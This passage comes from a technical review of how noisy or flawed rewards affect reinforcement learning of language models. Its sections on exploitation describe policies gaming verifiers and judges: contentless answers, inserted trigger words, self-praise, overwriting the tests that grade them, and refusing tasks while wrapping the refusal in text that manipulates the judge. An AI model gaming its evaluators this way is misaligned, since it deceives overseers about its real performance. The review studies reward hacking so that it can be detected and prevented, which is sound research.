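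The table shows the average reward on 90 validation problems, scored with the real tests, when 10% of verdicts flip. Before training, Qwen scored 0.487 and GLM 0.609.

| What flips together | Qwen, best | Qwen, final | GLM, best | GLM, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All verdicts in a group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test's verdicts in a group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
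| All verdicts on one rollout | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Nothing: each verdict flips alone | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Although $J$ is 0.8 in every row with flips, errors shared by a whole group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors in individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most settings had only one or two runs, but both models show the same pattern.

Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage, while flipping individual rewards scrambles the order within the group. Groups in which every rollout passes every test probably matter too, since they become common as the policy improves. Flipping all 16 rewards in such a group from 1 to 0 causes no update, because the rewards are still equal. If each reward is instead flipped independently with 10% probability, 81% of these groups contain at least one false rejection, and GRPO then penalises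 correct code.

With whole-group flips, Qwen's best score fell by 0.4 points at a 20% flip rate, 2.0 at 30%, 8.3 at 40% and 30 at 50%. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the 20% flip rate includes a loss of two points.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics. They used PPO, again without a KL penalty, on 57,000 problems with four rollouts each. When they flipped a problem's rewards, they flipped them for all four rollouts. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards, and to 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of problems. At 50%, training collapsed. Lv and colleagues did not test flips of single rollouts, arguing that these would only slow convergence. The results of Plesner and colleagues contradict that, at least for GRPO.

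Lv and colleagues suspected that rollouts with wrong answers still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer. Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then declined as the rollouts grew too long to finish. Most of the rise to 72.02% with noisy verdicts therefore didn't require any information about correctness, so it is weak evidence that the policy learned mathematics from those verdicts.

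In both experiments, errors were also unlikely to recur on the same problem. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, about 33 times per problem in 260 steps, so a problem with inverted rewards on one visit usually had correct ones on the next. Lv and colleagues used at most about a third of their training problems in the 150 steps they report, so few if any came up twice.

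### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied reward errors that repeated each time the model saw a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems whose answer keys were wrong answers the same model had produced.

The dataset came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that training on it came within five points of training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its supposedly wrong labels and found eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to match two forms of the same answer. Zhu and Kang then rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, an answer-matching program and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems.

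A policy trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Such labels match mistakes the policy already tends to make. Suppose it gives the correct answer in 50% of rollouts, one particular wrong answer in 30% and other wrong answers in 20%. If the label is the 30% answer, the reward rejects all correct rollouts and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.6 on this problem. Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation bias loop. Average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, because the policy could easily reproduce its own mistakes. Its outputs also became less varied.

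The policy did not collapse in the way Rad and colleagues saw, even though $J$ was negative on every problem. This is probably because a wrong answer to one problem is useless on another, whereas the habit of finishing with a boxed answer carries over. The inverted rewards in the code experiment favoured failure on every problem, and a policy can learn to fail in general.

Results were even worse when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, with accuracy falling 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Responses rarely match such labels, but a single accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, which may explain part of the drop.

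Real labelling errors caused losses, as artificial ones did. Zhu and Kang took 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected human errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Why a predictor's errors resemble wrong labels

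A learned predictor's weights are fixed, so it repeats the same errors on every pass through the data. It also usually starts from a language model trained on much the same text as the policy. It may therefore share the misconception behind a wrong answer and accept it, in which case the policy's most common mistake is also the most likely false positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two independent votes because their errors overlap so much.

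Predictors also fail more often on hard problems, whereas random errors would be equally common at every difficulty. According to the same review, one verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

A predictor's error can still do less harm than a wrong label, which rejects every correct rollout. In the example above, a predictor that accepts both the correct answer and the common wrong one has a $J$ of 0.4, so the policy still learns in the right direction. However, it also learns to give the common wrong answer more often than other wrong ones.

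In two experiments with real predictors, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B reached a true reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each verifier was used in one run, and the falling true reward with the smaller verifier suggests that its errors were not all harmless noise.

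Lv and colleagues trained three reward models to judge helpfulness, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the policies trained with the 75% and 65% models by a net 4% and 25% of comparisons, respectively. The variance of the reward models' scores fell along with their accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.067, so both lower accuracy and lower variance may have contributed to the much worse result with the 65% model.

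### Slower learning or a lower result

For a capable policy trained without a KL penalty, the evidence supports the claim that noise only slows learning, provided that errors are random and $J$ is well above zero. When the same errors recur each time a problem is repeated, noise lowers the final result. Even 10% wrong labels lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's policy by 1.5 points, and they saw no further improvement after three passes through the data.

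The flip experiments changed known verdicts at known rates, so Zhu and Kang's discovery of correct labels in the earlier dataset doesn't undermine them. Zhu and Kang also object to Lv and colleagues' result because real checkers don't err at random. This objection limits where the result applies but doesn't invalidate it.

The losses are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. On MATH-500, Zhu and Kang's policy lost just over three points with 50% wrong labels, and Lv and colleagues' policy lost 3.8 points with 40% flips. The models and algorithms differ, so the comparison is rough.

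Training budget accounts for some of the disagreement. With $J=0.7$, Rad and colleagues' policy had achieved 73% of the gain from clean rewards when training stopped. The accuracy curves were still rising, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended. A developer with the same budget gets a worse model, even if more steps would have closed the gap.

More steps don't always help. With random flips of whole rollouts, GLM4 9B reached its best score of 0.866 after 59 steps and then declined to 0.835. With clean rewards, it peaked later, at 0.905. This was a single noisy run on a small training set, but slower learning can't explain the gap.

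The flip experiments that disagree all omitted the KL penalty, so it can't explain their disagreement. The previous section showed that, in theory, the penalty leaves a permanent gap. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips. However, they had also removed clipping, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test. None of the experiments here isolates the penalty's effect.

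The choice of model matters more than the theory predicts. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated 40% flips, though it learned more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 at 30% flips. $J$ was still 0.4 for Llama, which in theory should only have slowed its learning. A policy that rarely succeeds has few correct rollouts to learn from, so noisy updates may ruin it before their average direction can take effect. On the easier coding problems, Plesner and colleagues' Llama model lost less than one point with 10% whole-group flips.

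### Controls with uninformative rewards

A policy's accuracy can rise even when its rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The paper attributes the gain to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has. A token probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so clipping never stops updates that raise it, but it does stop updates that lower it by more than 20%. Qwen's habit of reasoning in code grew from 65% of responses to over 90%.

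The explanation is disputed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to test problems in Qwen's original training data, and finds that only correct rewards steadily improved the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that such gains can also appear without this contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the effect depends on the starting model and the contents of the prompt.

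Whatever the cause, a developer needs a control run before crediting a predictor with an improvement. Suppose a predictor raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 25 points, which is 86% of the gain from true rewards. Random rewards already give 21.4 points, so the predictor has added only 3.6 of the 7.7 points that depend on correctness, or 47%. One suitable control is to shuffle the predictor's scores among the rollouts of each group, which keeps the size of the advantages but removes their connection to the rollouts. Format penalties should stay in place, so that the control includes whatever the policy learns from them. *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind, along with tests on several model families.

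Some of the flip experiments include such a control, in which the verdicts carry no information about correctness. In Rad and colleagues' runs, rewards with $J=0$ produced a gain of 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for clean rewards, so nearly all of the clean gain came from the verdicts. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, flipping half of all groups still raised Qwen's score from 0.487 to a best average of 0.599 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.113, probably because the penalty for missing code blocks remained intact. The 4-billion-parameter verifier's peak of 0.704 is within one standard deviation of that average, so one cannot tell from its single run whether the policy learned anything from its verdicts.

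## When the policy exploits predictor errors

An exploitable error is a false positive tied to a feature that the policy can learn to produce. Its rate rises during training because updates make the feature more common. A predictor that accepts almost no wrong rollouts before training may therefore accept nearly all of them a few hundred steps later.

### Why a rare error can take over

A KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model, so it might seem to keep rare errors rare. Suppose that training maximises the expected predicted reward $\hat r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. At the optimum $\pi^*$, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve this objective, so the quantity

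$$\hat r(q,o) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}$$

must be the same for every output $o$ of prompt $q$. Solving for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(o\mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{\hat r(q,o)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by the exponential of its predicted reward divided by the penalty strength.

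For example, suppose the reference model produces one kind of worthless output with probability 0.001, and the predictor scores it 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The overrated outputs get a weight of about 0.001 × 22,000 = 22, against 0.999 for all others, so they make up about 22 / 23 = 96% of the policy's output.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Final share if the original share is 0.001 | Final share if it is 0.000001 |
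|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

The rarity of overrated outputs gives only weak protection against exploitation. For them to reach half of the total, the score gap divided by $\beta$ must be 6.9 if they start as one in a thousand outputs, and this only doubles to 13.8 if they start as one in a million. Standard GRPO weakens the protection further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap.

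The example leaves out correct outputs, which also earn a high score. If 20% of the reference model's outputs are correct and the predictor also scores them 1, the overrated outputs reach only 0.5%, because both kinds grow by the same factor. Overrated outputs can still reach a large share if the prompt is hard or if the predictor scores them above correct ones. On a hard prompt where only one output in 10,000 is correct, the overrated outputs reach 87% and the correct ones 9%. If 20% are correct but the predictor scores them 1 and the overrated outputs 1.5, the overrated outputs reach 43%.

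Training would settle here, but GRPO can reinforce an output only after the policy samples it. The main *DeepSeek-R1* run used 512 rollouts per step. At that rate, an output with probability 0.001 appears about once every two steps, and one with probability 0.000001 about once in 1,950 steps. When the rarer output does appear on a hard prompt, it is probably the only accepted rollout in its group, so it gets the largest possible advantage.

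### Over-optimisation curves

The pattern was known before GRPO existed. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert describes over-optimisation as the true objective first improving along with the predicted one and then getting worse. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Lambert describes an early test from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

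Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put numbers on the curve. One reward model, called the gold model, stood in for the true reward, and they optimised policies against other reward models, the proxies. They then measured the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning it followed

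$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The gold score peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. It is back at its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to its logarithm, so the curve for one size could be predicted from others. Best-of-n selection reached both its peak and its decline at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did.

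In their experiments, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty therefore achieved no more than stopping earlier would have. Lambert expects a stronger penalty to reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, but these measurements don't support that.

Later work extended the curve and then replaced the formula. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same shape in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Removing the predictor as a component therefore doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data. With $M$ labelled comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, performance grows roughly as

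$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

This fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. Beyond a certain distance, further optimisation doesn't help unless the predictor learns from more data, and going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 10%. One explanation for the logarithm is that $M$ examples contain few outputs rarer than one in $M$, and concentrating a policy on such an output requires a KL divergence of about $\log M$. At that distance, the policy reaches outputs on which the predictor has never been corrected.

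These laws average over many prompts and kinds of error, so they don't predict which error a policy will exploit. The gold model is also a learned model.

### Injected errors: delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact checker to see how each one affected training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps, using a GRPO variant that normalises length differently. Each step used 64 new problems, with four rollouts per problem. The table shows the share of 500 fresh problems that the policies solved in one attempt.

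| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
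| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points with random false positives at a rate of 50%. It fell by 85 points when one word was accepted, even though the false-positive rate at the start of such a run can be very low.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points short when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 1. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved, though later than with a clean checker.

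When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy plateaued. By about step 50, it accepted almost every wrong answer, so the answers within nearly every group received equal rewards and training stalled. The improvement is smaller than the table suggests. The untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% of the problems when it sampled less randomly, so a policy that stops at 64% or 69% may have learned little arithmetic.

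The policy only added "Certainly" before a mostly sound calculation, but with "python" it learned to answer by imitating a program and making up the program's output. These answers were almost never right, so its accuracy collapsed.

#### What the trigger brings with it

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain it:

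$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t} A^*_i$$

$S_t$ is the set of rollouts with trigger $t$, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that the trigger tends to accompany correct answers. They then trained 51 OLMo policies, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. All the phrases already appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

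| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers spread and led to a plateau, whether they were common or less common at first. Phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and did no harm if they were rarer. The last two rows have almost the same conditional advantage, so only the phrase's frequency distinguishes the run that collapsed from the one that didn't.

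Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the loss follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but the final rewards of the four runs don't track the product. From the lowest product to the highest, the rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68. The sign of the advantage indicates what will happen if the trigger spreads, and the initial frequency helps determine whether it will.

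A trigger can fade even though the checker accepts every rollout that contains it and GRPO never gives an accepted rollout a negative advantage. Correct rollouts without the trigger earn the same reward, so if they are more common, the policy can learn to solve the problems first. Once nearly every rollout is correct, the trigger can add little reward.

A trigger that works only some of the time has even less effect. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, the Qwen policy began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word, and training was almost as good as with a clean checker. A correct answer always earned 1, while a wrong one with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, so as accuracy rose, relying on the trigger earned less than trying to answer correctly. By contrast, an exploit against a learned predictor works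 every time if the predictor has fixed weights and does not use sampling.

#### Why the initial error rate misleads

In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the result got worse, especially for OLMo. The policy probably learns to over- or underestimate when the range is one-sided, whereas a two-sided range still rewards answers centred on the true value.

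The same error also affects policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that false positive never occurred and the model learned as if the checker made no errors. With the "Certainly" error, it plateaued much lower than the base model, and when the checker accepted near misses, the model collapsed at every tolerance except the strictest. The main pattern held across three random seeds, under Dr. GRPO and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

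#### Occasional access to the true reward

Egashira and colleagues also alternated between the flawed checker and the exact one. When they used the exact checker on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed, though slightly later, and needed the exact checker on every second step to avoid collapse.

In most cases the policies kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the false-positive rate still rose to 1. The flawed checker then gave every rollout the same reward and caused no update, so the policies learned only on the steps with the true reward. A developer who looked only at the false-positive rate would wrongly conclude that the remedy had failed.

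### Verifiers in mathematics

With a natural predictor, nobody knows the errors in advance, so researchers need a second score that they trust more. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that is always lenient by the same amount raises its scores by a constant, so only a change in the gap between the two judges' scores during training indicates exploitation. A collapse alone is weaker evidence, since the predictor that caused a coding agent to collapse in Shum and colleagues' experiments also ranked many rollouts wrongly from the start.

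Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, applied such a comparison to verifiers that check a maths answer against a reference. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based checkers were right over 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but on average they rejected about 14% of correct answers. To reduce these false rejections, the paper uses a hybrid verifier, in which a language model checks only the responses that the rule has rejected.

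Qwen2.5-7B was trained using GRPO, without a KL penalty, on five versions of the reward. The trusted score came from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 responses. The table's scores are averages over six maths tests at each run's best checkpoint. The attack column shows how often 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer fooled the reward model in a separate test.

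| Model that reviews the rule's rejections | Average score | Successful attacks | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | – | No |
| Untuned 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3 | 12.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | 18.8% | Yes, from about step 450 |
| General Reasoner verifier, 1.5B | 57.0 | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify, 3B | – | 0.4% | No |

Fine-tuning had made the verifier more accurate. Among the responses that the rule had rejected, the share of correct ones that the verifier accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But at about step 450 the training reward jumped, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The policy had begun to submit answers with no mathematical content, and its test accuracy collapsed. The average of 55.6 comes from before the collapse.

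The rule almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it offered no protection because it rejects an empty answer and then passes it to the language model, which has the flaw. In a hybrid of this kind, the false positives of both stages add up.

The exploitation recurred with other data. On a second maths set, it appeared at step 400, and the policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with the rule alone. On general science questions, it appeared after about 200 steps, and the final policy did slightly worse than the untrained model.

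xVerify gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. During training with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was still rising at the last reported checkpoint, step 550. Huang and colleagues offer two reasons. A verifier that writes before it decides can be steered by text in the answer, and training on a bare verdict may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features. They recommend verifiers of this kind, on the strength of one training run and a clear difference in the attack tests.

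However, the evidence doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, because two verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, one of them fine-tuned, also survived training. The attack tests also didn't reliably predict which exploits the policy would find. In those tests, fine-tuning had cut the success rate of meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet meaningless text was one of the policy's two main exploits.

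### Process models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems. The only reward came from a model that scores each reasoning step. With a Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

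The two models failed differently because they turn step scores into a reward differently. The Skywork reward is the chance of success estimated after the last step, and the policy trained on it learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. The Qwen model detects the first wrong step, and its reward is the lowest step score. A policy that attempts nothing makes no wrong step, and the policy trained with this reward ended up writing the same contentless sentence for every problem.

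On new problems, the Skywork-trained policy averaged a reward of 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. When another model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. This drop is the 43% of the gain mentioned earlier. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy is too low for better mathematics to explain most of it.

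In static tests, Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions and found that the scores from both families of models barely changed. They also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. The search raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95 but did not raise the Qwen model's score at all. Yet the policy exploited the Qwen model faster and more completely. The search inserted tokens into existing solutions, whereas the policy could also leave the solution out.

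These problems were far too hard for the policy, so it had almost no correct rollouts to reinforce, which favours exploitation according to the exponential-weights argument. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the collapse, though, because Gupta and Joshi list a similar one on grade-school problems in a study called *VeriGate*.

### Judges that grade against criteria

Judges of open-ended responses often grade against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak and a strong judge on medical and science questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% in both domains.

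The reference panel consisted of three frontier models. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical, wrong share of new credits | Science, wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
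| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could occur because the policy runs out of real improvements, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical judge about as much as the smaller policy did.

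The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. It accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim that the response never made, or gave credit for merely being on the right general topic. Training produced more of the judge's ordinary mistakes rather than leading the policy to an unusual flaw.

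A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, frontier models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy covered more of the listed points, but its responses became less factually correct and less concise. The predictor was faithful to the reward, but the reward left out part of what the designer wanted.

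#### How soon a policy finds a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to the reward from a natural judge. Each response received the judge's ordinary score, plus 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each of the eight combinations of four features and two datasets.

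The policy exploited six of them. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed a threshold. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses. A ratio of 1 means the feature has no association with success.

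| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Specific words | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Specific words | Instruction following | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Layout | Instruction following | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy found features associated with success more quickly. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' result, because training on the ordinary score already reinforces such features. In the arithmetic experiments, rarer triggers that accompanied wrong answers faded away, but self-praise took over after more than 450 steps despite its low odds ratio. Wang and colleagues added the bonus to the ordinary score, so self-praise always increased the reward for a good response, whereas a correct answer in the arithmetic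 task already received the maximum reward.

After onset, the feature usually spread fast, with its share rising by at least 40% within 100 steps, except when the feature was the layout. When Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the layout spread.

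The damage showed in the tests closest to the training task. In the medical runs, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training. On Arena-Hard, some of the affected policies lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging this benchmark also gives higher scores to the same features.

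Both studies looked for signs of exploitation that can be detected without a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled responses from the policy with the rubric provided, then measured how much less likely those responses were under the policy without it. This gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Wang and colleagues gave an agent the training logs without the true scores. By comparing early responses with late ones, the agent detected all six cases of exploitation and placed most of them close to the right step. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three.

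### When the evaluating judge is fooled too

All these measurements depend on a trusted score, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where that score failed. Their trusted score came from a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which rated responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce these ratings, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The smaller models' ratings then served as the reward in GRPO training, which ran for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty.

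After fine-tuning, the direct and reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well. However, policies trained with direct judges of any size showed the classic over-optimisation pattern, in which the training reward rises while the gold score falls. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters gave better results than a direct judge with 14 billion.

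The responses showed, however, that the best of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to avoid the task and surround the refusal with text that led the judge to rate it as appropriate. The gold judge scored such responses highly even though Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against manipulation to its instructions. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. As the judge for Arena-Hard's creative-writing section, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the 8-billion-parameter model above several frontier systems.

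The exploit may have transferred because of how the reasoning judges were trained. They learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its ratings, and policies trained with judges that lacked this reasoning did not reach such high gold scores. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the policy could find those weaknesses without ever receiving a score from the gold judge.

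A gap between the predictor's score and the trusted judge's score is therefore evidence of exploitation, but if both scores come from language models, exploitation can occur without producing a gap. This is most likely when the judge also supplied the predictor's labels, as in this study. Unit tests, exact answers and human readers share fewer of a language model's blind spots. The researchers in this study found the problem by reading the output.

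### Runs in which no exploitation appeared

Many flawed predictors were not exploited during training, in some runs because the policy could not reliably produce the outputs that the predictor wrongly rewarded. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings, the checker's false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the flaw only delayed learning. A policy can't easily control its answer length that precisely, and it exploited the checker more successfully when the range was wide or near its usual length.

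An error can also be too specific for a policy to gain much by learning to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which trained a policy for 800 steps on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. The training reward was 8 points too high, but false positives did not become more common and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. A gap in one problem's tests, like a wrong answer key, can't be exploited on the next problem, whereas a learned predictor's errors are more likely to recur across problems.

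In other runs, the policy could have exploited the predictor's error, but its starting behaviour made the error hard to find. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, only two biases went unexploited, one towards blessing phrases in instruction following and the other towards the special layout in medical answers. Both features were probably very rare in those tasks. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their untuned verifier was not exploited. It failed many attack tests, including the simplest, but they suspect that the policy was not capable enough to find the weakness. If so, the verifier is safe only for policies like that one.

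Training before reinforcement learning can make it easier for a policy to find an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, gave eight models a task in which they could overwrite the tests that graded them, and two learned to do so. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on demonstrations, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to use it within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly used it even after the fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a model on another model's outputs may unknowingly teach it such an exploit.

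Collapse can also depend on the random seed. In a study by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed with five of ten seeds. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem half the time, and three runs would all miss it one time in eight. The successful xVerify result comes from a single run, so it doesn't rule out collapse with other seeds.

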